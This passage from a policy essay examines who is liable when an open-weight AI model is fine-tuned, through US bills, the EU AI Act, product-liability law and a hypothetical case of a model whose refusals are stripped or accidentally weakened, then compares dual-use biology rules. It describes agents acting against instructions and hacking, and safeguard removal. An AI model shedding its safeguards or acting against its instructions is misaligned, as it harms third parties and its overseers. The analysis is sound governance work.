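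Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Its ideas may continue in other legislation, since Title VII of a discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office reuses the bill's section headings almost word for word. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), that draft would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm.

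### The proposals of late 2026

By October 2026 the White House had also come to favour lawsuits over new rules as a way to keep AI safe, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Experts doubted, however, that existing law covers AI agents that act against their instructions. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected the policy to lead to disputes over who pays. In March the White House had asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers for third parties' crimes. The two positions are compatible if developers pay when their own systems go wrong and criminals pay when they misuse them, but that division doesn't cover a model that a well-meaning third party has accidentally misaligned.

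Congress was mostly responding to agents that had broken into computer systems. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act. The draft, which has not become law, would clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue those developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

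If a stranger fine-tunes an open-weight lab's model and runs it as an agent, a court could see the agent as the lab's, because the lab created nearly all of its abilities, or equally as the stranger's, because the stranger gave it its instructions, tools and final training. A liability rule for agents needs to define whose agent it is, much as the AI LEAD Act tries to do with substantial modification.

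The same uncertainty affects the SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November, promising civil penalties, emergency powers over dangerous models and freedom for states to go further (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the discussion draft that followed would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

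One critic reads the draft SAFE AI Act as extending this liability to versions that other people fine-tune later. That reading is unconfirmed, because the sponsors' release does not mention such a rule and Hashim and colleagues describe liability only for developers' own models. Even if the critic is right, the visitor might gain nothing, because the Act is aimed at frontier models, which the lab's chat model may not be. The assistant also did not act against her itself but gave advice that a landlord acted on. The Act is still only a draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

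The duty of care that Senate negotiators were discussing in September is narrower still. Stan reports that it would cover only the most capable models and require developers to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models. A developer whose open-weight model was a few months behind theirs might have no duty under the bill.

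### Whether liability would end open release

The main objection to all of these proposals is that labs would stop publishing weights. In a summary of the AI LEAD Act, the Senate Judiciary Committee replies that the bill would hold companies accountable for their choices without stopping them from innovating. But the bill includes strict liability, so a lab could exercise "all possible care" and still have to pay.

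Strict liability creates a particular problem for anything a company gives away. Suppose a release is worth $10 million to its users, earns the lab $1 million and causes $2 million of expected harm. Society gains $8 million. But if the lab has to pay for all of the harm, it would lose $1 million by releasing the weights, so it keeps them private.

One remedy is a *safe harbour*, which protects a developer from liability if it meets certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 was the first stand-alone bill to offer AI developers this protection in exchange for transparency, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). Developers would have to publish a description of the model and its key design specifications. PYMNTS notes that the protection would apply only when licensed professionals, such as doctors and engineers,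 use the product.

A safe harbour for open weights could require more relevant precautions. The lab might have to fine-tune its own model as an attacker would, publish the results, and release a standard safety test for modifiers to run. Meeting these conditions would cost a known amount, which a small lab could budget for. But the conditions could become outdated and protect labs that have stopped reducing the risk. The AI LEAD Act avoids this by letting courts consider compliance with safety rules without treating it as a complete defence, but that gives developers much less certainty.

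Another remedy is to cap developers' liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, and the law limits their total liability per accident. A similar arrangement could make open release insurable, but it would conflict with Weil's proposal, because a cap removes the company's responsibility for the extreme losses he wants it to consider. Supporters of developer liability have to choose between making release affordable and making labs take the worst outcomes fully into account.

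### Applying the view to the boiler case

In the deliberate version, the landlord and the hobbyist are still more to blame than the lab, but the visitor can also recover damages from the lab if it was careless in publishing a model whose safeguards were so easy to remove. She would need to show that stronger safeguards were available and would have stopped the hobbyist. A warning would not have helped, because he wanted to remove the refusals.

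In the accidental case, a warning might have been enough. If the lab knew, or should have known, that harmless training data can weaken refusals and didn't tell its users, it shares responsibility with anyone else who was careless. If it gave a clear warning and provided a test that the hobbyist ignored, her claim against it is weak.

Supporters of strict liability would make the lab pay in both versions, provided the court accepts that the release caused the visitor's injury. The lab could then try to recover the money from the hobbyist, the firm or the landlord. This is the only form of the view that compensates her when everyone was careful, but the best argument for it is based on catastrophic risks, which are far more serious than bad advice about a boiler.

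## The case for dividing duties along the supply chain

The firm that built the landlords' assistant could have asked it a few dozen questions about boilers before selling it. A rule that makes only the hobbyist or only the lab liable gives the firm little reason to do so. Some writers on open-weight models would therefore give each party in the supply chain its own duty, based on the decisions it makes. Several parties could then be responsible for the visitor's injury, each for a different failure.

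### Responsibility follows control

Buytaert argues that people who could have prevented a harm should answer for the choices they controlled. He once wanted an agency to approve software as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs. He gave up the idea because the FDA approves a drug for particular uses, while people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. He now prefers the way governments regulate cars, where manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards and drivers separately pass a test.

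This principle does not excuse the lab, which controlled the training, the testing and the decision to publish, and still controls what it tells people afterwards. Buytaert's project, Drupal, cannot make anyone stop running old code, but its security team keeps privately reported flaws quiet until a fix is ready and then tells site owners to upgrade. A lab that discovered a month after release that ordinary fine-tuning weakens its model's refusals could publish a similar warning, and careful modifiers would then know to test.

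The person who controls a step may not understand it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that modifiers may know little about how the original model was built, and that its developer cannot predict every change others will make. In the accidental version of the boiler case, the hobbyist controlled the training, but the lab was more likely to know the danger. Dividing duties by control therefore works only if the developer also has a duty to pass on what it knows.

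### Fifteen measures and who leads them

The non-profit Partnership on AI and the code-hosting company GitHub held a workshop in April 2024 to work out who should do what. Partnership on AI's resulting report, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, lists 15 measures and names the parties that should lead each one. Developers lead or share the lead on 12, including filtering training data, testing for misuse and publishing guidance for people who build on the model. Deployers have six and hosts five. Modifiers' only task, shared with deployers, is to add safety measures suited to the model's new use.

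That is a short list of measures for the people who change the model. Partnership on AI gives modifiers a supporting role in seven others, and it expects that policymakers will need to pay them closer attention as this part of the industry matures. It also separates misuse, such as deliberately stripping safeguards, from reckless use by people who are misguided or uninformed. Better documentation mainly helps with reckless use.

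Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, give modifiers a larger role. They propose that the original developer test its model under general conditions and publish the results, and that whoever customises the model then test it again in the setting where people will use it. If someone keeps a copy of the original, investigators can later test both versions with the same question. If only the modified version gives the dangerous answer, the fault probably lies with the modification.

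Open weights suit this method well because anyone, including an expert hired by the visitor, can keep a copy of the original model. But the comparison would clear the lab too easily. In the deliberate version, the lab's model would pass because it refuses to explain how to sabotage a boiler, even if its refusals were very easy to remove. To expose that weakness, the lab would have to publish results from fine-tuning its own model on both harmless and harmful data.

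### Hosts and inference providers

A host that only stores files can see who uploaded a model and how often people download it, but not how they use it. Partnership on AI therefore wants these hosts to act on reports of abuse, enforce their terms and make models built for harm harder to find. It also suggests that hosts could review a model's documentation before accepting it. A review might catch a model advertised as unrestricted, but not one misaligned by training data that looks harmless, such as plumbing questions. Reviews would also slow down developers who publish frequent revisions, and could turn the host from a neutral platform into a publisher.

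Scale is another obstacle. Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face, the largest of these repositories, hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many apparently modified versions of others. No staff could examine them all, but a host could run a short automatic refusal test on its most downloaded models and show the result next to the download button. The firm would then have learned something useful about the hobbyist's model.

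An *inference provider* runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it. Like the developer of a closed model, the provider can see requests, refuse them and close accounts. Partnership on AI says inference providers should monitor use directly.

The case for giving hosting providers this duty gets stronger as models grow. The largest open-weight models have more than a trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer, so most people who want a version with its safeguards removed would have to rent access to one. The provider could reasonably ask customers who run such a model at scale what they use it for. It would not need to ban these models, since some customers use them to study how safeguards fail.

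The duty doesn't reach people who run smaller models on their own machines, and a provider in a country with lax rules may not ask its customers anything. Monitoring also takes away some of the privacy that leads people to choose open weights. Monitoring is easier to justify for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon than for one that gives bad advice about boilers.

### A narrow rule for modifiers

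Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI compare three approaches. Governments could regulate modifiers directly, require original developers to guard against modification, or rely on tort law and voluntary guidance. They recommend issuing guidance now. They also say any regulation of original developers should require them to consider how others might change their models. They would regulate modifiers only if evidence of harm builds up, partly because the costs would fall hardest on small firms.

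They also sketch a possible rule for modifiers, which would cover only people who modify an already regulated model. Modifiers would have duties if they knowingly or deliberately made significant changes to the model's safeguards, or had another reason to believe that their change could create an unacceptable risk. They would have to register with a regulator and show either that the change did not raise the risk too much or that they had dealt with the risk.

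If the lab's model were regulated, the hobbyist would clearly fall under this rule in the deliberate version. He might well not register, but a regulator could prove that failure far more easily than it could prove that his training run contributed to an injury. In the accidental version, he would have duties only if he had reason to expect trouble, for example because the lab had warned that this kind of fine-tuning was risky. Such a warning would make him legally responsible for checking.

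The proposal acknowledges that many of the duties it considers for original developers, such as monitoring fine-tuning and withdrawing access, are impractical once the weights are public. It also concedes that, in March 2025, verifiable examples of modified models causing concrete harm were "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because injuries are difficult to trace back to a modification. A government that waits for clear evidence could therefore wait a long time, even if the harm is real.

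### What the EU requires of model providers

The European Union has gone furthest in dividing duties by law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts most duties for general-purpose models on the *provider*, meaning whoever develops such a model and places it on the EU market under their own name. The duties still apply when the model is free, as long as it is supplied as part of a commercial activity. If a company uploads its model to someone else's repository, the company is still the provider, not the repository.

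The European Commission, which enforces these rules, says providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give businesses that build on the model information about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

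Many open-weight developers are exempt from some of the duties on this list. A developer need not prepare the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative if it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage under a free and open-source licence, and does not make money from the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

The exemption does not cover models that pose *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models, open or closed, must test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

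One reason for the exemption is that open release already makes a model transparent. Open release does reveal the architecture, but nobody can tell from the weights alone how much fine-tuning the model's refusals will withstand. The lab must publish usage information to qualify, but that requirement does not clearly cover a warning about fine-tuning. The law therefore excuses the lab from preparing the kind of document that might have helped the hobbyist and the firm.

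### The one-third rule

A fine-tuned model can count as a new model under the AI Act, but the Act does not specify when the modifier becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that uses more than one third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

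The new provider's ordinary duties cover only the change. It must document what it altered and what data it added, but does not have to describe the whole model again. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the new provider must also take on all the risk duties for the modified version.

A standard estimate shows how high the threshold is:

training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Suppose the lab trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, and the hobbyist fine-tunes it on one million tokens, roughly 4,000 short questions and answers about heating and plumbing.

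| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| The hobbyist's fine-tuning | 1 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ |

The hobbyist would need five million times as much training to reach the threshold. Training on the same data three times would triple his total but make no practical difference. Some methods of removing refusals edit the weights directly, without any training.

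If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model without systemic risk is one third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². That is 63 times lower than the ordinary threshold in this example, but still about 79,000 times what the hobbyist used.

The hobbyist is therefore not a provider in either version of the boiler case. The lab is the provider of its own model, but that model was trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Unless the Commission designates the model as a systemic risk, the lab has no duty under these rules to test how easily others can remove its safeguards. California's SB 1047 would have required the original developers of the largest models to consider the risk from modified copies, but nobody in this example has that duty.

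### Why the threshold is so high

The European Commission gives several reasons for the threshold. It expects a modification on this scale to involve a significant amount of new data and to change a model enough to matter to regulators and to businesses that use it. It also believes the original provider of a systemic-risk model could not reasonably foresee how such a change would affect the risk. Above all, it wants most people to be able to adapt models without taking on a provider's paperwork. It accepts that few modifications may currently reach the threshold, but says the rule is mainly forward-looking and open to revision.

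Foreseeability supports leaving responsibility for small changes with the original developer, because a lab can easily foresee that someone will cheaply remove its model's safeguards. For a model with systemic risk, the provider's duty to assess foreseeable dangers arguably already covers this removal. The gap in responsibility is widest for models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, whose providers have no such duty.

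Computing power is also a poor measure of how much a modification matters. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, which examined ways to improve a model after its initial training. Most of the techniques raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. If a small training run can add that much ability, the one-third rule will miss important gains in capability as well as the loss of safeguards.

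The rule does usually let modifiers work out in advance whether it applies to them. A rule based on risk would be less predictable. Hacker and Holweg suggest combining the two, with a computing threshold alongside a structured check of whether the change adds or increases a risk. That would cover a hobbyist who misaligns a model deliberately. It might also cover one who does so by accident, provided that someone had told him to look for lost refusals.

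The current wording leaves some room for this approach. The one-third computing figure is only indicative, so a regulator could argue that removing a very capable model's safeguards significantly changes its systemic risk, however little training it took. However, the European Commission treats the figure as the deciding test in its questions and answers. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

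### The July 2026 amendments

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the duties of model providers unchanged. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the main change was to postpone most rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety parts in machines. These rules will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

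Two of the amendments divide responsibility in ways that could also work for open-weight models. One concerns a business that turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one and so becomes its provider. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the original provider is no longer responsible for that particular system, but it must help the new provider by handing over documentation, explaining known limitations and ways the system can fail, and giving access for testing. The one-third rule includes no such duty to pass on knowledge. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

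The other amendment bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Users violate the ban only if they use a system to produce such material. Providers violate it if they supply a system intended to produce such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and that people can foreseeably and repeatedly use to produce it "without requiring significant technical modification".

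Responsibility then depends on what makes a modification significant. If "significant" means difficult or expensive, a provider whose safeguards can be removed for a few cents remains responsible and has a strong reason to build sturdier ones. If it means a large change in what the system does, almost any successful removal of safeguards would count, and the modifier would become responsible. The European Union did not define the phrase, but it said that the steps a provider must take once people get round its safeguards should be reasonable given how it released the system, and it named open-source release as an example.

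### Product liability from 9 December 2026

A breach of the AI Act and an injury can each occur without the other. The visitor would seek compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The July regulation did not amend the directive. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable when a defect causes death, injury or damage to private property.

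Under the directive, anyone who *substantially modifies* a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially also counts as a manufacturer. A change is substantial if it meets the threshold in product-safety rules. Where those rules set no threshold, a change is substantial if it creates or increases a hazard and alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. The new manufacturer can avoid liability for defects in parts that the modification did not affect.

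This creates an awkward incentive, similar to the one in the AI LEAD Act. If a lab predicts in its risk assessment that people will strip the model's refusals, stripping them may not count as a substantial modification, and the hobbyist who does it may not become a manufacturer. A lab that never considered the possibility could find it easier to shift liability to the hobbyist. Hacker and Holweg want the directive and the AI Act to share one test, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer. This would cover a hobbyist who deliberately strips refusals under their own risk-based test, but not under the Commission's one-third rule.

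The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects a hobbyist who gives his model away and earns nothing from it. The lab's position is less certain. A university that publishes weights for research is probably exempt, but a company that publishes them to attract customers to a paid service may be acting commercially.

A business that builds free software into a product it sells has no such protection. It is liable for defects in the free component as if it had made the component itself, so the firm would be liable for defects in the hobbyist's model. If a defect in the firm's product helped cause the harm, the firm owes her just as much even if a third party, such as the hobbyist or the landlord, also contributed.

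The firm's best defence might be that it supplied information, not a dangerous product. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though its column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when it should have said minutes. That case arose under the old directive, and the preamble to the new one still says that information is not a product. But an assistant that composes advice for each landlord is software, which the new directive covers. No court has yet decided whether such an assistant counts as information or as a product.

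### Whether a shared duty becomes nobody's duty

Critics of shared responsibility worry that each party will leave the work to the others. Partnership on AI acknowledges this risk, citing studies that suggest responsibility can end up "falling through the cracks" in complicated supply chains.

Suppose, for illustration, that the lab, the hobbyist and the firm each have a 70 per cent chance of catching the dangerous advice, independently of one another. It gets past all three about 3 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If each relaxes because it expects the others to test, and its chance falls to 30 per cent, the advice gets past all three about 34 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A single careful tester would miss it only 30 per cent of the time. The chances may also not be independent, since three parties that run the same public safety test will all miss the same problem.

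Each party should have a specific task that it cannot pass on, and another party's failure should not excuse its own. Under a general duty to "take reasonable care over the supply chain", each party can leave the work to the others. With specific tasks, a regulator can easily check whether a lab published its fine-tuning results, a modifier compared refusals before and after training, and a deployer tested the finished product on the questions its customers ask.

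Compensation should work differently, because a victim should not have to work out which of several companies failed. The directive allows *joint and several liability*: if two businesses are liable for the same injury, the victim can recover the full amount from either, and the businesses can dispute between themselves how much each should pay. This gives each business a reason to care whether its suppliers and customers meet their duties.

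Neither remedy helps much if the landlord uses the hobbyist's model without a business in between. Dividing duties can make such a case less likely but cannot guarantee that anyone will pay.

### Who owes what in the boiler case

In the deliberate version, the landlord is still most to blame. The hobbyist failed in his duty by publishing a model stripped of its refusals with no limits on its use, and the firm failed by selling landlords an assistant built on a model advertised as unrestricted. The host shares responsibility if it knew what the model was for and kept promoting it. If the firm rented the model from an inference provider, the provider should have asked why a repair service needed a model that never refuses. The lab is responsible only if it neglected its own duties, for example by never testing how easily the model's refusals could be removed.

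In the accidental version, the lab should have warned modifiers that harmless data can weaken refusals, the hobbyist should have compared his model with the original, and the firm should have tested the assistant with questions about boilers that keep shutting themselves off. Each is responsible if it didn't do its part. The firm's failure would probably be the most serious, because the firm knew exactly who would use the assistant and for what, and was the last party able to catch the mistake.

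Current EU law would produce only part of this result. The AI Act gives the hobbyist no duties as a model provider, and it does not require the lab to test for or warn about the danger. The assistant is probably not a high-risk system, because it is not part of the boiler. The visitor's best claim is against the firm under the Product Liability Directive. If she can persuade a court that bad advice from software is a defect, the firm will have to compensate her even if it tested the assistant carefully.

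## How dual-use life-science research assigns responsibility

A product-liability claim can help victims only after they have been harmed. The rules on risky biological research rely little on victims' lawsuits. They give identified people duties before an experiment begins and again before anyone publishes the results, and they penalise neglect of those duties even if nobody is hurt.

The rules cover *dual-use research of concern*, meaning life-science research that others could readily misapply to cause serious harm. The scientists who do it usually want to prevent disease, but the worry is that somebody else will use their findings as a weapon or that a dangerous organism will escape from the laboratory.

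### The Fink report and its advisory board

The American system grew out of *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 National Research Council report usually called the Fink report after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. Letters containing anthrax had killed five people in 2001. In 2002, *Science* published an account of how researchers had synthesised poliovirus, and a member of Congress accused the journal of printing a blueprint for terrorists.

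Enemark (2017) recounts in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* that the committee identified seven kinds of experiment as the most likely to have weapons potential, including work that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible. The committee wanted scientists largely to govern themselves, without a ban on these experiments. Universities' existing biosafety committees would review them in advance, journals would check manuscripts voluntarily, and a new national board would advise everyone.

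The government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board has 25 voting members from fields such as microbiology, law enforcement and scientific publishing, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. In 2007 the NSABB defined dual-use research of concern as work that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could "directly" misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. The word "directly" keeps the category small, since almost any advance in biology might eventually help a determined attacker. The definition also spares researchers from answering for results that nobody could have expected.

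The NSABB proposed a system of oversight to go with its definition, but *Why Has Not There been More Research of Concern?* records that the proposal still had no official response in late 2011. The board could only advise, and had no power to stop an experiment or a publication.

### The H5N1 dispute

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had produced a form of the virus that could travel through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had done similar work. The US government had funded both projects. Fouchier's team had submitted its paper to Science, and Kawaoka's to Nature.

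Koos van der Bruggen, who helped develop the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, said in an interview for Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that Fouchier had complied with American and Dutch requirements and that his laboratory had upgraded its containment for the project. Those requirements mostly concerned keeping the virus inside the building. The argument began when Fouchier wanted to publish, after the knowledge already existed.

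In December 2011 the NSABB advised the journals to publish both papers without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its chair said that people with a legitimate need to know should still get those details, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Fouchier replied that countries with outbreaks needed the full results to recognise dangerous mutations and stamp them out early. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that he also thought terrorists had far easier options.

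The two groups and their colleagues, 39 researchers in all, agreed in January 2012 to pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting recommended full publication, and in March the NSABB reversed its advice after reading revised manuscripts. The board was unanimous on one paper and split 12 to 6 on the other, Fouchier's (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

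Partial publication would have been hard to carry out, though it had looked like a sensible compromise. Openly published research is free of American export controls, but withheld findings may need a licence before anyone can discuss them with a foreigner. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis*, a paper on a later controversy, notes that these controls would have kept the H5N1 details from public health partners abroad, who had some of the best reasons to see them.

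Some Dutch officials wanted to block publication outright, but the only legal tool they could find was an EU regulation on exporting goods and technology with both civil and military uses. In April 2012 the Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to Science, an American journal. No European government had applied the regulation to a scientific paper before. He might have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000 for publishing without a licence. He applied under protest and received the licence, and Science published the paper in June.

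Erasmus went to court anyway to challenge the principle. The regulation exempts "basic scientific research", and Fouchier said his work qualified, although van der Bruggen points out that Fouchier had elsewhere described it as a way to find vaccines and prevent bird flu. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. CIDRAP, in *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, interpreted the ruling to mean that similar Dutch studies would also need a permit.

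In mid-2015 the Amsterdam appeal court annulled that ruling, holding that Erasmus had no case to bring because it had already obtained its licence. The court did not decide whether the work was basic research or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. In *Gain-of-Function Debate*, an August 2015 presentation, van der Bruggen (2015) still described the legal basis for licensing such publications as unclear. He thought most people assumed researchers still had to ask for a licence.

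Because the check came so late, the Dutch government could only allow publication or censor it. Enemark proposes a licence for *targeted export*, which would have given the government a third choice by letting researchers send sensitive findings to selected recipients. The United States responded by starting to check earlier, when scientists apply for funding.

### From review to prohibition

In March 2012 the United States adopted a policy requiring federal funders to screen proposals involving any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins. If a project met the definition of dual-use research of concern and was likely to have one of seven effects, such as making the agent easier to spread, the funder had to weigh the risks and benefits and agree on a plan to reduce the danger. It could also refuse to fund the project. A second policy, in September 2014, also made universities and other institutions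 responsible for identifying and overseeing this research. Epstein finds that either policy would have caught the H5N1 experiments.

In 2013, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set a stricter test for H5N1 work. Officials above the funding agency had to confirm that a proposal met seven conditions, including that no safer method could answer the same question and that the virus could arise through natural evolution. Epstein considers the natural-evolution condition the most important and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a pathogen would never appear in nature, research on it mainly protects people against a danger that the research creates.

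Accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, including a shipment of live anthrax, shifted attention from terrorism to safety. That October the White House paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause ended in 2017, when HHS adopted a broader review for projects expected to create or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. An HHS committee had to examine these projects before the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or another agency could fund them. The committee saw only the proposals that agencies referred to it, and they referred only a handful.

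In May 2024 the US government combined the general rules on dual-use research and the special review for pandemic pathogens into one policy. Epstein criticises the new policy for dropping the No Blue Sky principle. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and ordered a replacement policy. *Gain-of-function* research gives an organism new or enhanced properties. Much of it is harmless and routine, so the scope of the suspension depends on how "dangerous" is defined.

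The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. Research counts as dangerous if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes closely resemble the Fink committee's list, but the government now refuses to fund such experiments, whereas the committee wanted scientists to review them. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes this refusal as the first explicit prohibition. The policy also covers every biological agent, while the 2012 and 2014 rules covered only those on a list. A proposal like Fouchier's would probably be ineligible for federal funding today.

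### Who does what under the 2026 policy

The *principal investigator*, the scientist who leads the project, must identify and report dangerous research. Before applying for federal money, the investigator must decide whether the research is, or could become, dangerous gain-of-function work, and confirm the answer in writing. If the results start to look like prohibited research after the grant arrives, the investigator must stop at once and tell the institution and the funder within 24 hours.

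The institution reviews the work through a committee of at least five experts with no conflict of interest. When a project might produce one of the seven outcomes, the committee and the investigator first analyze its risks and benefits. If the funder is interested, the committee and the investigator add a full assessment and a plan for keeping the work out of the prohibited category. A named official must also certify that the application is truthful, and the committee checks at least once a year that the scientists are following the plan.

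The funder then does its own check and passes potentially dangerous projects to a single independent review body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days. The funder still makes the final decision. The review body must include experts in biology, biosafety, ethics and national security. It may audit up to a quarter of all negative answers each year to discourage investigators from simply answering "no".

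Journals have the weakest role. The policy only suggests that editors consider extra review for manuscripts describing potentially dangerous work, so a journal can publish without that review. By the time a manuscript reaches a journal, the government is relying on decisions that other people made months or years earlier.

An institution or scientist that breaks the rules can lose current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation may count against the whole institution. Recipients must also accept that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, so a false statement could lead to a fraud case under the False Claims Act. The government does not have to show that anyone misused the research.

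This system is still being set up. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to form their committees, and the 2025 funding suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review process is in place.

### The check at the DNA supplier

Someone who wants to misuse published findings may need to order synthetic DNA. The supplier can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is. It did not do the original research and may know nothing about it, but it is often what Calabresi called the least-cost avoider, because it can stop a suspicious order more cheaply than almost anyone else.

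Companies began nucleic acid screening voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to the poliovirus synthesis of 2002 and the screening software that private firms developed a few years later. In 2024 the US government made buying from suppliers that screen a condition of federal life-science funding, but it relied mostly on suppliers' own statements that they screened.

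A stronger policy followed on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that suppliers that want federally funded customers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory will have to refuse any job an approved screener has not authorised. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screeners and that HHS will keep a public list of approved suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

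A privately funded laboratory can still buy from a supplier that screens nothing. Much of the industry wants Congress to require screening, partly because firms that screen now compete with rivals that avoid the cost. DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a June open letter calling for such a requirement, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would cover every supplier selling to American customers, as AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that foreign suppliers might respond to such a law by adopting screening to keep their access to the American market.

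### Funding conditions and binding law

Most of the American rules described so far are conditions of federal funding, so a scientist who never takes it can ignore them without committing an offence. Other rules apply no matter who pays for the work.

The American select-agent rules are the main example. They cover a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax and Ebola virus. Laboratories must register before they hold these agents, and the people who handle them must pass an FBI security check. Anyone who knowingly possesses a listed agent without the required registration can go to prison for up to five years. Institutions also face civil penalties. Texas A&M University paid $1 million in 2008 over violations that included failing to report a worker's infection.

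| Rule | Who must follow it | Most serious consequence |
|---|---|---|
| US research policy of July 2026 | Scientists and institutions that take federal life-science money | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility and possible fraud claims |
| US DNA-screening policy of November 2026 | The same recipients, when they buy synthetic DNA or RNA | The same |
| US select-agent rules | Anyone in the United States who holds a listed agent | Prison |
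| Dutch export licensing, as applied in 2012 | Anyone sending controlled technology out of the EU | Up to six years in prison |

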